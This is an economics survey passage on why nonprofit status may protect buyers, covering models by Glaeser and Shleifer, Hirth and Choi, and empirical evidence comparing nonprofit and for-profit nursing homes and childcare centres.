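Eldar (2026), in *The Organization of Social Enterprise*, disputes the idea that founders who seek donations need the ban. He studies organisations that help poor people by doing business with them, such as microfinance lenders and firms that train and employ the long-term unemployed. An employer sees how well each worker does and can adjust the training, whereas a charity that only pays for courses learns much less. Where people's abilities vary widely, a founder who cares about results has good reason to gather this information whatever her legal form, and a for-profit founder can show that she cares by asking for only small donations.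 Eldar concludes that without tax benefits, founders would prefer the for-profit form. He also objects that Glaeser and Shleifer's model equates doing good with doing more and assumes that founders already know how to do it. Both objections are strong for development work, but Eldar does not consider nursing homes, day care centres and hospitals, where the customers are the ones who need reassurance.

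His conclusion also gives tax a larger role than Glaeser and Shleifer did. They pointed out that the Sierra Club was founded before the United States had an income tax, and that volunteers, who get no deduction for their time, supply nearly 40% of nonprofits' labour. In a later paper, however, Glaeser wrote that tax advantages "lie at the heart of many non-profits". A model without taxes can show that nonprofits might arise without tax advantages, but not how much of today's nonprofit sector would survive losing them.

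Employees can also need protection. An actor who joins a repertory company learns a style and repertoire that are worth little elsewhere, so the company could later underpay her. A professor in a town with one university faces a similar risk. Since a nonprofit manager gains less from holding down wages, employees may be more willing to learn skills that only one employer can use. In separate work on volunteers, Vlassopoulos finds that the ban helps make an employer's unwritten promises believable, but only in activities where the people running the organisation care about the service. Ghatak and Mueller (2011), in *Thanks for nothing?*, are more sceptical about workers who accept less pay because they believe in the cause. They argue that managers like the nonprofit form when such workers are plentiful, and that for-profit firms would drive nonprofits out if firms had to compete for these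 workers.

Existing nonprofits show some signs of soft incentives. Warren's *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* collects several studies. One found that nonprofit hospitals pay their chief executives more in salary and less in bonuses than for-profit hospitals do. Another found that credit unions charge lower penalty fees and higher introductory interest rates on credit cards than banks do, so less of the price is hidden in the small print. These studies support the claim about incentives better than the claim about founders, since they compare organisations that already exist.

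Warren also reports that nonprofits behave more like for-profits when they are short of money. We would expect this if d is close to 1 for the first few dollars, which keep the nonprofit operating, and falls only after that. Buyers would then get the least protection from a nonprofit in financial trouble.

### What the result depends on

Glaeser and Shleifer say the ban works only if shading hurts the buyer, donor or employee, brings in money, and has some non-financial drawback for the founder.

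The model depends on shading having a non-financial cost. Suppose that a nursing home could save money by shading with no effort, no guilt and no risk to anyone's reputation. The nonprofit founder would still take the saving, since 80 cents' worth of perquisites is better than nothing. The ban only reduces the founder's gain from shading, so it can deter shading only if there is also a cost to weigh against that gain. In the earlier case of the missing night aide, the cost was the unhappy staff and the risk of a scandal.

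The harm must also fall on someone whose trust the founder needs. If it falls on outsiders, the price does not drop when she cuts quality, and she gains nothing by giving up the right to take profits. The ban on taking profits must also last, because a founder who could later convert the firm and pocket the profits would have committed herself to very little. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the commitment "pretty credible", though they admitted there were some abuses.

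Buyers must know which firms are nonprofit, as Vlassopoulos points out, or they cannot pay more for the form.

The most restrictive assumption is that the founder sells only once. Vlassopoulos lets her sell repeatedly to buyers who remember how she treated them or hear about it from others. If she shades quality more than she promised, they stop believing her and pay only what they would in a one-off sale. A founder who cares enough about future sales will therefore keep her word. Vlassopoulos shows that such a founder always prefers to run a for-profit, because she can earn buyers' trust and still take the profit in cash.

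In the nursing home example, with A at 5 and m at 3, a for-profit founder needs little patience to keep her word. If she limited her shading to the ideal 0.0625, she would earn 5.25 on every sale. By cheating she could earn 5.81 once, but no more than 3.10 on each sale after that. She earns more by keeping her word as long as she values the next sale at 21% or more of a sale today. That threshold would be higher if buyers were slow to notice cheating or quick to forgive it.

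Glaeser and Shleifer's assumption that quality is visible weakens their case for the nonprofit form. If buyers can see shading and trade is frequent, reputation can deter it without a ban on profit. The case is stronger for Hansmann's buyers, who never find out, and for those who buy once or cannot easily leave. Glaeser and Shleifer recognise this when they suggest that patients' ability to switch doctors easily or get a second opinion partly explains why nonprofit hospitals are common but nonprofit doctors are not.

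For services where buyers care a great deal about quality, Vlassopoulos finds a middle range of patience in which only a nonprofit can sustain a reputation. Higher profits shrink this range, so the profitability prediction still holds in his model.

In *Non-Profit Status and Relational Sanctions* (Choi 2015), a selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form even when buyers make repeat purchases. Choi assumes that results depend partly on luck, as when a patient does badly after good surgery. Buyers cannot tell bad luck from cut quality, so they stay away for a while after any bad result, and even honest firms lose business. They have to stay away longer from a for-profit firm to keep it honest, because it gains more by cutting quality. If bad luck is common, these longer boycotts can cost the founder more than the ban on distributing profits does, especially when profit margins are thin.

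Choi's result holds only if each extra dollar of perquisites is worth less to the founder than the one before. If every dollar of perquisites were worth the same fraction of a dollar in cash, as in the basic model, the founder would always choose the for-profit form. Both forms also provide the same quality on average in his model, so a study that found no difference in quality between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals would be evidence against Glaeser and Shleifer's version of contract failure but not against his.

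## When profit-seekers pose as nonprofits

If buyers pay more for care from a nonprofit, founders who intend to give poor care have a reason to set up nonprofits too. *Consumer information and competition between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes* (Hirth, 1999) uses the term "for-profit in disguise" for a profit-motivated firm that takes nonprofit status to exploit buyers' trust.

Even the selfish founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model cut quality less when running a nonprofit, so wanting money is not enough to make a founder dangerous to buyers. The impostor is a founder who can still get nearly the full value of each dollar of profit, perhaps by paying herself an inflated salary. The ban on taking profit then hardly changes what she gains by cutting quality.

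### When the status tells buyers something

A signal separates honest sellers from cheats only if cheats would lose more by sending it than they would gain by being believed, and honest sellers would lose less than that gain. A ten-year warranty on a washing machine does this fairly well, because the maker of a reliable machine rarely has to pay for repairs, while the maker of a bad one pays often. Nonprofit status could work the same way, because a caring founder minds giving up profit less than a cheat does.

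In Hirth's model, honest nonprofits compete with open for-profits and with for-profits disguised as nonprofits. The honest nonprofits aim for the highest quality they can afford. Hirth shows that nonprofit status can be a credible signal of quality under certain conditions.

Suppose good care costs a small nursing home $250,000 a year more than poor care, and families value the difference at $300,000. An openly for-profit home gives poor care and earns $100,000. If families trust every nonprofit, they pay nonprofits an extra $300,000, so an owner who poses as a nonprofit and gives poor care makes $400,000. The owner can take that money only as perquisites, and d is again the value of a dollar taken that way. Posing as a nonprofit is therefore better for the owner if 400,000d is more than 100,000, which means d must be above 0.25.

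Families become warier as impostors arrive. If only a share h of nonprofits are honest, families pay an extra $300,000 × h, and impostors keep arriving until posing as a nonprofit is no more profitable than operating openly as a for-profit. Honest homes can cover the cost of good care only if h is at least one half.

| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.33 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest share of nonprofits | 100% | 67% | 33% |
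| Extra that families pay a nonprofit | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Honest home's surplus or loss | $150,000 | $50,000 | –$50,000 |

Under the strict ban in the first column, no profit-seekers pose as nonprofits. In the middle column, nonprofit status is less reliable but still useful. Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, describe this outcome in Hirth's model: patients cannot be sure of better care at a nonprofit, though they may get it on average, and for-profits attract some patients with a better price. In the last column, the honest homes lose money and close unless they have gifts or subsidies, so nonprofit status soon means nothing. The turning point is at d = 0.4.

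Tax exemption makes the problem worse. If for-profit homes pay a fifth of their profit in tax and nonprofits pay none, posing as a nonprofit becomes worthwhile at 0.2 instead of 0.25, and honest homes fail at 0.32 instead of 0.4.

### How trusted nonprofits can improve their rivals

Hirth also finds that nonprofits can raise quality among for-profit firms. Suppose a for-profit home could attract 100 families, 40 of which can judge care, perhaps because a relative is a nurse. If the home charges full price for poor care, it loses those 40 but makes $2,000 a month on each of the other 60, or $120,000. If it gives good care, it keeps all 100 but makes only $1,000 a month on each, or $100,000, which is $20,000 less than it would make by cheating.

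Now suppose that a trusted nonprofit opens nearby and attracts 40 of the 60 families who cannot judge care. If the for-profit home cheats, it keeps only 20 families and earns $40,000. If it gives good care, it keeps 60 families and earns $60,000. The 20 uninformed families who stayed are better off without having done anything to protect themselves. The effect depends on trust, because worried families will not move to a nonprofit they suspect is a for-profit in disguise.

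According to Horwitz and Nichols, Hirth concluded that differences in quality can disappear where nonprofits have a large enough share of the market. A study that finds equal quality in nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes therefore doesn't refute him. This makes his theory hard to test, because we would also expect equal quality if legal form made no difference. Comparing markets is more informative than comparing homes, and Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found in *Competitive spillovers across nonprofit and profit nursing homes* that for-profit quality rose with nonprofits' market share.

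### Evidence of for-profits in disguise

In *Are Non-Profit Firms Simply For-Profits in Disguise?*, Malani and Choi (2004) looked for disguised profit-seekers by studying executives' pay and turnover at 2,700 nursing homes. Nonprofit homes tied pay less closely to financial results than for-profit homes did, which suggests weaker incentives to pursue profit. But their executives' turnover depended more on financial results. Malani and Choi's explanation is that American tax rules penalise nonprofits for paying bonuses out of profit, so a nonprofit that wants profit has to rely on the threat of dismissal. They also found little systematic difference in how the two kinds of home rewarded quality.

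This weakens the evidence from hospital bonuses in the previous section, because a nonprofit may avoid bonuses for tax reasons while caring about profit as much as anyone. It does not show that the homes were profit-seekers posing as nonprofits. Malani and Choi say only that nonprofits behaved as if the people in charge wanted profit. Even an honest home has to replace its manager if it keeps losing money, and they allow that competition might force such a home to behave this way.

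Horwitz and Nichols tested this differently, using American urban hospitals. They reasoned that a for-profit in disguise would earn more where it competed with fewer honest nonprofits, so nonprofits' average profit margins should be higher in markets with many for-profits. They found no significant effect. Nonprofits in those markets did offer more of the profitable services and fewer of the unprofitable ones. But an honest hospital might do the same if its neighbours took the best-paying patients and left it short of money, and Horwitz and Nichols thought this explanation fitted better than Hirth's. They could not exclude a small number of impostors. Profit margins are also a poor way to detect impostors, since one that pays out its profit as salary records it as a cost.

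### Do nonprofit managers cheat just as much?

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, denies that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy than for-profits. It argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers gain from cheating is a mistake. In its view, both will cheat, because each manager does the best she can for herself, in income or leisure or both, and poor quality costs less money and takes less work.

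The complaint about method doesn't apply to Glaeser and Shleifer, who also assume that each founder does the best she can for herself. In their model, both founders cut quality. The comparison matters because a buyer choosing between them wants to know who will cut it less.

The point about work is more serious because the version of the model set out earlier assumes that cutting costs takes effort, so a lazy manager cuts less. In a real nursing home, cheating often saves effort, because it is easier to ignore the night shift than to supervise it. Malani and David (2008), in *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?*, mention that Ortmann and Schlesinger raised a similar objection in 2003, suggesting that nonprofit founders might replace the pursuit of profit with laziness.

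In the earlier case of the missing night aide, the value of leisure can lead a nonprofit manager to make the same cut as a for-profit owner. Dropping the aide saves $100,000, which is worth $80,000 to the nonprofit manager if d is 0.8. Suppose that unhappy staff and the risk of a scandal are as bad for either manager as losing $90,000. The for-profit owner then drops the aide, but the nonprofit manager does not. Now suppose that having one fewer aide also saves each manager supervision work that she would pay $15,000 to avoid. The gain rises to $115,000 for the owner and $95,000 for the nonprofit manager, so both drop the aide.

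Even with leisure counted, the difference between them is still $20,000. If the scandal felt as bad to them as losing $100,000, only the for-profit owner would cheat. The difference disappears if the nonprofit manager gains at least $20,000 more from slacking than her for-profit counterpart does. That is quite possible in a large organisation, because shareholders may object to a lazy manager and a nonprofit has none. Hwang and Lund argue that a sense of purpose can replace shareholders' monitoring, which would narrow the gap in leisure. So the critique's central step depends on how much managers value leisure and who stops them from taking it. If they care only about money and leisure, the critique is right and both will cheat.

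### The falling price and the cheapest signal

According to the article, the market price will fall. Buyers can see prices, so nobody can overcharge them. Because they cannot see quality, they pay only for the quality they expect. Eventually, both nonprofits and for-profits can afford to offer only the lowest quality.

This adds little to the claim that both managers cheat. A single low price prevails only if buyers expect the same quality from both forms. In the previous section's nursing home example, with m at 3, buyers took $3,000 off the for-profit's price for shading and $1,920 off the nonprofit's. Two prices can coexist as long as nonprofits shade less and buyers know it. Regulation also complicates the argument, because American governments set many nursing home prices and minimum standards. That limits how far prices and quality can fall, but it may also prevent an honest home from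 charging the higher price it needs.

The article accepts that nonprofits give away part of their resources and that this makes some of their transactions trustworthy, but argues that consumers usually cannot tell which ones. For example, an undergraduate cannot know whether the nonprofit form protects her, because her fees may be paying for research. Glaeser and Shleifer's model cannot resolve this objection because the founder in the model sells only one service.

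The critique is also persuasive about the cost of the signal, because an inefficient cheat gives up very little by becoming a nonprofit. With d at 0.8, a founder who could make $1 million a year loses $200,000 by taking her profit as perquisites, but one whose bad management would leave her only $50,000 loses $10,000. Glaeser and Shleifer's own result that founders with high costs choose the nonprofit form supports this. Honest founders who meant to spend the surplus on care also lose little, so buyers may be unable to tell devoted nonprofits from incompetent ones. *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) found that the worst nonprofit nursing homes were the most likely to exit after public information improved, which would fit this account.

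The nonprofit form may be a poor signal of what a founder is like and yet a good commitment, because a commitment changes what she does. Glaeser and Shleifer's main result depends only on the commitment, and it holds even if all founders are identical. An inefficient founder still gains less from cutting quality under the ban on distributing profits than she would without it. The ban does not stop her from giving bad care through incompetence.

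### Choi's reply from repeated dealing

The article adds that buyers have other ways to protect themselves, which reduces their need for nonprofits. One is to stop buying from a seller, but Choi shows that this can work in the nonprofit's favour. His model matches the critique for a single sale, where neither kind of seller would make any effort, so the buyer would refuse to buy from either.

In repeated dealing, buyers boycott a firm after any bad result, for just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. Let r be the chance that good care turns out badly, and also the chance that poor care turns out well. In the long run, an honest founder's average return per period is

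what she takes home from an honest sale − (r / (1 − 2r)) × what she would gain by cheating once.

The second term, the cost of undeserved boycotts, is smaller for a nonprofit founder.

Suppose a home charges $100,000 a month, and good care costs it $80,000 while poor care costs nothing. An honest for-profit owner takes home $20,000 and could gain another $80,000 by cheating. A nonprofit founder can turn the first $20,000 of profit into perks worth $18,000 to her, but anything beyond that is harder to enjoy or hide, so each further dollar is worth 40 cents. She could gain only $32,000 by cheating. If r is 10%, a founder averages $10,000 a month with a for-profit and $14,000 with a nonprofit, so a selfish one chooses the nonprofit. If r is 1%, she averages about $19,200 with a for-profit and $17,700 with a nonprofit, so she chooses the for-profit. With these numbers, her choice changes when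 r is just under 4%.

If the founder values next month's income 1% less than this month's and r is 10%, buyers must boycott the for-profit for almost 11 months after a bad result, while three months is enough for the nonprofit.

This largely explains why Vlassopoulos reached the opposite conclusion about patient founders. Luck plays no part in his model, so an honest firm never suffers a boycott. Choi agrees that the for-profit form is better in that case.

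All the founders in Choi's basic model want only money, including those who start nonprofits. Nonprofit status still protects customers because it makes large gains hard to take out of the firm, so Choi thinks regulators should focus on large payouts rather than small perks.

His reply works only if buyers know the firm's costs and the odds of bad luck, so that they can choose the right length of boycott, and if many separate families stay away together. Choi admits that both are difficult. He also notes that if buyers could punish a firm efficiently by paying less for a time, instead of leaving, no sales would be lost and the nonprofit form would only add waste.

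Leisure is a problem here too, because Choi treats good care as an expense of the firm. On that assumption, the ban on distributing profits reduces the value of what a cheating manager saves. If good care takes the manager's own time instead, cheating saves her the same hours in either kind of firm. But she takes home less at a nonprofit, so she has less to lose from a boycott, and buyers would have to boycott the nonprofit for longer than the for-profit to deter her.

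## Do nonprofit nursing homes and childcare centres give better care?

If the ban on paying out profit protects buyers, a nonprofit should give better care than a for-profit that charges the same price. The difference should be largest in the aspects of care that buyers cannot check. Nursing homes offer the best evidence, because governments inspect them and keep detailed records of their residents' health.

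### What 82 studies found

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies, most of them American, with data from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other studies had mixed results or no significant differences.

This count does not measure how large the differences were, so the reviewers also pooled the results for the four most common measures of quality.

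| Measure | Nonprofit relative to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number or training of staff | 1.11 times as high | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers (bedsores) | odds 0.91 times as high | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | odds 0.93 times as high | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Breaches of regulations found by inspectors | 0.90 times as many | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four results favour nonprofits, but the intervals for restraints and breaches include 1, so those two differences could be due to chance. Nonprofit homes provide about 25 more minutes of nursing time per resident per day. Their rate of pressure ulcers is 0.59 percentage points lower, a difference of about one resident in 170.

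Comondore and colleagues estimated that residents of American nursing homes would receive 500,000 more hours of nursing a day if nonprofits ran every home. A later review, *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, gives the same number as a yearly total, which understates the estimate by a factor of 365.

Many of the studies counted government homes as nonprofits, but this does not seem to explain the result. Of the 34 studies that compared for-profits with private nonprofits alone, 16 favoured nonprofits on every significant measure and none favoured for-profits on every significant measure.

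The gap varied between studies by more than chance would produce. The reviewers checked whether the country, the year or the quality of the statistical adjustments explained the variation, and none did. The 11% staffing gap is therefore an average over situations that probably differ a good deal.

The review also did not compare costs. A home that charges more and employs more nurses may be selling a better service to people who want one. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) found that for-profit homes gave lower quality in five of six categories but also charged about 10% less. The lower price may have matched the lower quality, in which case the homes had not cheated families.

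### Different residents and different payers

Nonprofit and for-profit homes also have different residents. A simple comparison overstates the quality of nonprofit care if nonprofits attract healthier people, and understates it if the sickest people choose nonprofits because they have the most to gain from good care.

Nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes differ in who pays for care. Cho and Zhu (2025) show in *Limiting For-Profit Provision in Nursing Home Markets* that American for-profit homes are more common in poorer areas. They also take more residents on Medicaid than nonprofit homes do, even when the two compete in the same local market. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with little money, pays homes relatively low rates.

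Cho and Zhu built a model of the Californian market to find out why nonprofits provide more nursing. They estimate that a nonprofit values each extra day of care at about $33 more than the profit it earns from that day, while for-profits place no significant extra value on it. But they attribute the higher quality to the customers nonprofits seek rather than to this motive. They argue that because nonprofits have higher costs and cannot compete with for-profits for Medicaid residents, nonprofits aim at people who will pay more for better care.

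Their model makes this conclusion easier to reach, because the only non-financial motive it includes is a wish to provide more days of care, not better care. Cho and Zhu also find that a Medicaid resident costs a nonprofit about $40 a day more than a for-profit, and they attribute about three-quarters of the difference to quality they could not measure, such as better equipment and accommodation. Hansmann would expect a for-profit owner to cut some of that spending.

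In England, the quality gap between nonprofit and for-profit care homes depends heavily on who pays. In *Resident funding and care home quality*, Bach-Mortensen, Goodair and colleagues (2025) used inspection ratings for 14,444 homes between 2021 and 2023 to estimate each home's chance of being rated "Good" or "Outstanding", after adjusting for residents' needs, staffing and other differences.

| Share of residents who pay for themselves | For-profit homes | Nonprofit homes | Gap |
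|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.1% | 85.6% | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 87.3% | 87.9% | 0.6 points |

Ownership generally made no significant difference in homes where more than half of the residents paid for themselves. Among homes that served only state-funded residents, government homes were 14.0 points ahead of for-profits, and nonprofits were 6.9 points ahead of for-profits. (The abstract swaps these two figures, but the article's other estimates also put government homes ahead.) The overall nonprofit advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at homes registered for older people.

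The gap in quality between nonprofit and for-profit homes closes when residents pay for themselves. Hidden quality alone can't explain this, because these residents' relatives can't see the night shift either. Money probably matters more here. A 2018 report by Britain's competition regulator found that self-funded residents paid 41% more, on average, than state-funded residents of the same home. A for-profit home that relies on the lower fee has to cut costs to earn a return for its owners, while a nonprofit doesn't need to earn one. Residents may see that the care is poor but find it hard to switch homes when the state is paying.

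### Using distance in place of a lottery

The cleanest experiment would assign people to nursing homes at random, but it is unlikely to be run. Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) instead used distance, in a method economists call instrumental variables. People tend to choose a home near where they live, so someone who lives one kilometre from the nearest nonprofit and six from the nearest for-profit is more likely to enter a nonprofit than someone with the reverse distances. If neither person chose where to live with nursing homes in mind, distance works rather like random assignment.

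Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of people who live nearer a nonprofit home enter a nonprofit, compared with 40% of people who live nearer a for-profit home, and that the first group has two fewer hospital admissions per 100 people. Distance changed the type of home for 20 in every 100 people, so the two avoided admissions must come from those 20. Nonprofit care therefore prevented one admission for every ten people whose choice depended on distance.

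Grabowski and colleagues studied Americans who entered nursing homes in 2004 and 2005 to recover after a hospital stay. Patients in nonprofit homes were less likely than those in for-profit homes to return to hospital within 30 days, and they improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning.

Hirth, Grabowski and colleagues (2013) used the same method in *Effect of nursing home ownership on hospitalization of long-stay residents*, which covered 278,848 people who stayed at least three months. Of 20 earlier estimates, 12 had found fewer hospital admissions from nonprofit homes, seven no difference and one more admissions. Nonprofit homes could have had fewer admissions because their residents were healthier, but when the researchers used distance, the nonprofit advantage was at least as large as in the ordinary comparison. The method does not always favour nonprofits. In an earlier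 study of dialysis clinics, it eliminated an apparent link between ownership and patients' survival.

This approach assumes that people who live near nonprofits are otherwise similar to people who live near for-profits. Cho and Zhu found that nonprofits cluster in richer areas, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Hirth and colleagues adjusted for local income and for poverty among the elderly. They also argued that where nonprofits are common depends on a city's age and old patterns of charity, which have little to do with today's residents. That is plausible, but it cannot rule out every difference between neighbourhoods.

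Fewer hospital admissions are harder to interpret. Hirth and colleagues found signs that nonprofits were more willing to treat a sick resident on site. This is often better for the resident, because frail people commonly pick up infections and become confused in hospital. In one study, reviewers of medical charts judged two-thirds of such admissions avoidable. But a home can also have few admissions because it fails to notice when residents are ill.

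Deaths and hospital admissions need to be considered together, as Australian records show. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) followed 205,079 people for a year after they entered a nursing home between 2013 and 2018. It matched residents on age, illnesses, medicines and earlier hospital use. In areas just outside the big cities, residents of government homes had a 32% lower risk of an unplanned hospital admission than residents of nonprofit homes, but a 20% higher death rate.

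Residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher death rate than residents of nonprofit homes in the cities (95% confidence interval 9% to 18%) and a 17% higher rate just outside them (9% to 26%). Death rates did not differ in remote areas. Unlike in the American studies, the risk of an unplanned admission did not differ significantly between for-profit and nonprofit homes in any area. Rahja and colleagues could not match on everything that affects survival, and they did not account for staffing, so nonprofit homes may have had lower death rates partly because they had more nurses. Even so, the differences are large, and homes cannot misreport deaths.

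### Homes that change owners

Researchers can also follow the same home through a conversion, a change of legal form that lets a nonprofit home start distributing profits. The building and the neighbourhood stay the same, which removes many of the differences that spoil other comparisons. During the period Hirth and colleagues studied, roughly 75 American homes a year made this change and roughly 75 made the reverse one.

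*Does Nonprofit Ownership Matter for Firm Performance?*, which covers American nursing homes from 2006 to 2017, found that nonprofits in financial trouble were more likely to become for-profits. Their operating margins then rose because the new owners cut costs. Contract failure predicts that some of those cuts would reduce quality that buyers cannot check. *Does Ownership Conversion From Nonprofit To For-Profit Benefit the Public?* (2019) found that quality was lower just after conversion but not in the long term.

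This does not fit easily with the distance studies. If the ban on paying out profit improves care, removing it should lower quality permanently. The homes may have already cut care before they converted. As Warren reported, nonprofits act more like for-profits when money is short. *Ownership Change and Care Quality* (Hass, Abrahamson and Arling, 2022) found that Minnesota homes sold between 2014 and 2019 already had lower staff retention and quality-of-life scores in 2013. Comparing a failing nonprofit with the for-profit that replaces it tells us little about healthy nonprofits.

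The other possibility, which is less favourable to the theory, is that the effect comes at least partly from something other than the ban on paying out profit. Nonprofit homes also have tax exemptions, gifts and perhaps more committed staff, and the distance method measures the combined effect of these and the ban.

Other changes of ownership give some support to the idea that for-profit control harms care. A study cited by Ben-Ner and his co-authors found that quality fell when American local governments transferred homes to for-profits, but not when they transferred them to nonprofits. Rahja and colleagues cite recent research in which homes bought by for-profit companies had more hospital admissions and complaints over the next two years, which is too short a period to tell whether the decline was permanent. The conversion studies therefore cast doubt on whether legal form has a large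 and lasting effect, but they are a poor guide to how a solvent nonprofit would behave if its managers could suddenly keep the profit.

### Is the gap larger where families cannot see?

A general advantage for nonprofits could have many causes. Contract failure predicts more specifically that for-profits will fall behind nonprofits only on what families cannot see. Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012), in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, tested this in Minnesota using data from 2006.

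Minnesota is a good place for the test because the state sets prices according to a resident's medical condition and the home's location. A home cannot charge more for better care, so the explanation offered for Germany, that for-profits are worse because they are cheaper, does not apply. The researchers had data on 219 nonprofit, 99 for-profit and 49 local government homes. They ranked ten outcomes by how easily a visiting relative could judge them, and adjusted for nursing hours, chain ownership, local incomes and county.

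The table shows the differences between nonprofit and for-profit homes as percentages, converted from the published estimates. For falls, infections, breaches and drugs, a lower number is better.

| Outcome | Visibility to families | Nonprofit relative to for-profit | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | High | +7.5% | No |
| Infections | High | –5.9% | No |
| More visible breaches of regulations | High | –7.6% | No |
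| Enjoyment of food | Partial | +1.3% | No |
| Feeling of safety | Partial | +1.2% | No |
| Comfort of surroundings | Partial | +1.2% | Yes |
| Antipsychotic drugs without a diagnosis of psychosis | Partial | –10.2% | No |
| Less visible breaches of regulations | Partial | –14.3% | Yes |
| Residents' satisfaction | Low | +1.4% | Yes |
| Relationships with staff and other residents | Low | +2.0% | Yes |

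As the theory predicts, nonprofits do better on both of the least visible outcomes, while none of the three most visible differs significantly. The less visible breaches included untested generators and badly maintained smoke detectors, which no visitor would notice. Nonprofit homes without a religious affiliation showed the same advantage in satisfaction and relationships, so religious devotion does not explain it.

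The evidence is weaker than the last column suggests. The estimate for visible breaches is imprecise enough that the true gap could be as large as the one for hidden breaches. When the researchers removed the adjustment for county, the gap in visible breaches grew to 18%, slightly more than the 16% for hidden ones. In the residents' survey, too, the nonprofit advantage is not clearly larger where quality is harder to check. Measured against the usual variation between homes, it is about as large for the comfort of surroundings, which a relative can partly judge, as for satisfaction.

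The ranking is open to dispute. Ben-Ner and colleagues classed breaches of housekeeping rules as less visible, though visitors soon notice a dirty corridor. The researchers treated residents' satisfaction as nearly invisible because many residents are confused and relatives cannot tell whether the home or the illness is making a resident unhappy. That is true of some families, but relatives who visit every day probably have a fair idea of the cause.

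Staffing is a bigger problem for the theory. Ben-Ner and colleagues say that even a weekend visitor can judge the ratio of nurses to residents. If so, for-profits should have to match nonprofits on staffing, yet the international review found its clearest gap there. The Minnesota averages also imply that nonprofit homes provided about 9% more nursing hours per resident. A defender could reply that visitors see the day shift but not the night shift. That may well be right, but then staffing belongs among the partly hidden outcomes and the ranking needs to change.

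The Minnesota study may also understate the gap. Because the researchers adjusted for nursing hours, the table leaves out any harm that for-profits cause by employing fewer nurses, which was the form of cheating in the case of the missing night aide. Federal checks in five large states also found that state inspectors had overlooked serious problems in 8% to 33% of the inspections compared. If for-profits are worse on the problems that inspectors overlook, the true gap is larger than the recorded one.

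Families in Maryland rate nonprofit nursing homes higher than for-profit ones. Millar, Diehl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Nursing Staff and Family Members' Appraisal*, used a 2023 survey covering 218 homes. On a ten-point scale, relatives gave nonprofit homes an average of 8.25 and for-profit homes 7.16. The gap of 1.09 points fell to 0.79 when the researchers accounted for whether homes met two minimum staffing levels, and to 0.51 when they also accounted for staff turnover, the size of the home and a few other features. Measured differences in staffing, size and location therefore explain about half of the gap.

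Only 27% of the relatives replied, and some may have rated nonprofits highly because they already trusted them. But if the ratings reflect the care, families can see much of the nonprofit advantage after their relative has moved in. That fits Hansmann's version of contract failure less well than Glaeser and Shleifer's, in which buyers can see poor quality but cannot prove it. It also raises the question of why families who can see the difference do not move their relatives elsewhere.

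### Whether nonprofits improve their rivals

All these comparisons understate the benefit of nonprofits if nonprofits also improve nearby for-profits, as Hirth's model predicts. Grabowski and Hirth found support for this prediction when they compared markets, and they also found that overall quality in a market rose with nonprofits' share.

But nonprofits may simply be more common in places where people demand good care from every home. Grabowski and Hirth therefore relied on differences in nonprofits' share that were related to growth in demand for nursing care and to the local share of nonprofit hospitals. Ben-Ner and colleagues object that both could affect quality directly. For example, hospitals compete with nursing homes for some patients, so a strong nonprofit hospital might push every home in town to improve. The finding gives Hirth's theory some support, but it depends on the assumption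 that neither factor affects quality directly, which the data cannot fully test.

In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes. Spillovers could explain that, but so could similar rules and funding.

### Childcare

Being unable to check quality should do less harm in childcare than in nursing homes, because parents can change childcare centres more easily than families can move a frail relative.

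Michael Krashinsky and Gordon Cleveland later tested Krashinsky's 1970s idea about parents and trust. In *The Nonprofit Advantage* (2009), they used observers' ratings of Canadian childcare centres and found that nonprofits were better on average. The advantage was concentrated in thick markets, where there are enough families to support many centres, and largely disappeared in thin ones.

The ban on paying out profit is the same in a village as in Toronto, so it cannot produce this pattern by itself. A simpler explanation is that a city has enough parents who want and can afford unusually good care to fill a centre that specialises in it, while a village nursery has to suit everybody. This resembles Cho and Zhu's account of Californian nursing homes, in which nonprofits specialise in customers who value quality.

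The 1995 US study *Cost, Quality, and Child Outcomes* compared about 400 childcare centres in California, Colorado, Connecticut and North Carolina. For-profit and nonprofit centres were similar in overall quality in the first three states, but for-profits were worse in North Carolina, which had the least demanding licensing rules of the four. We would expect this if strict rules prevent some of the same cuts in quality that the ban on paying out profit discourages. A nursery that must employ one adult for every four babies cannot save money by employing one for every six, whether or not it is run for profit. However, North Carolina was the only state in the comparison with lax rules, so something else about it could explain the difference.

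The same study found the highest quality in centres with extra resources, such as those run by public agencies, public schools or employers. They used the money to pay staff more and hire better-qualified people. Many nonprofit nurseries have cheap premises or grants, so part of their advantage comes from having more to spend on each child. This supports Ellman's argument that nonprofit nurseries have no reason to spend more unless they receive donations. However, a for-profit owner who received the same subsidy could keep some of it.

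In Australia, where inspectors rate every childcare centre against a national standard, nonprofit centres have also been more likely than for-profit ones to be rated above it. This does not show that nonprofit status is the cause, because the ratings do not adjust for subsidies, pay or the families that each centre serves.

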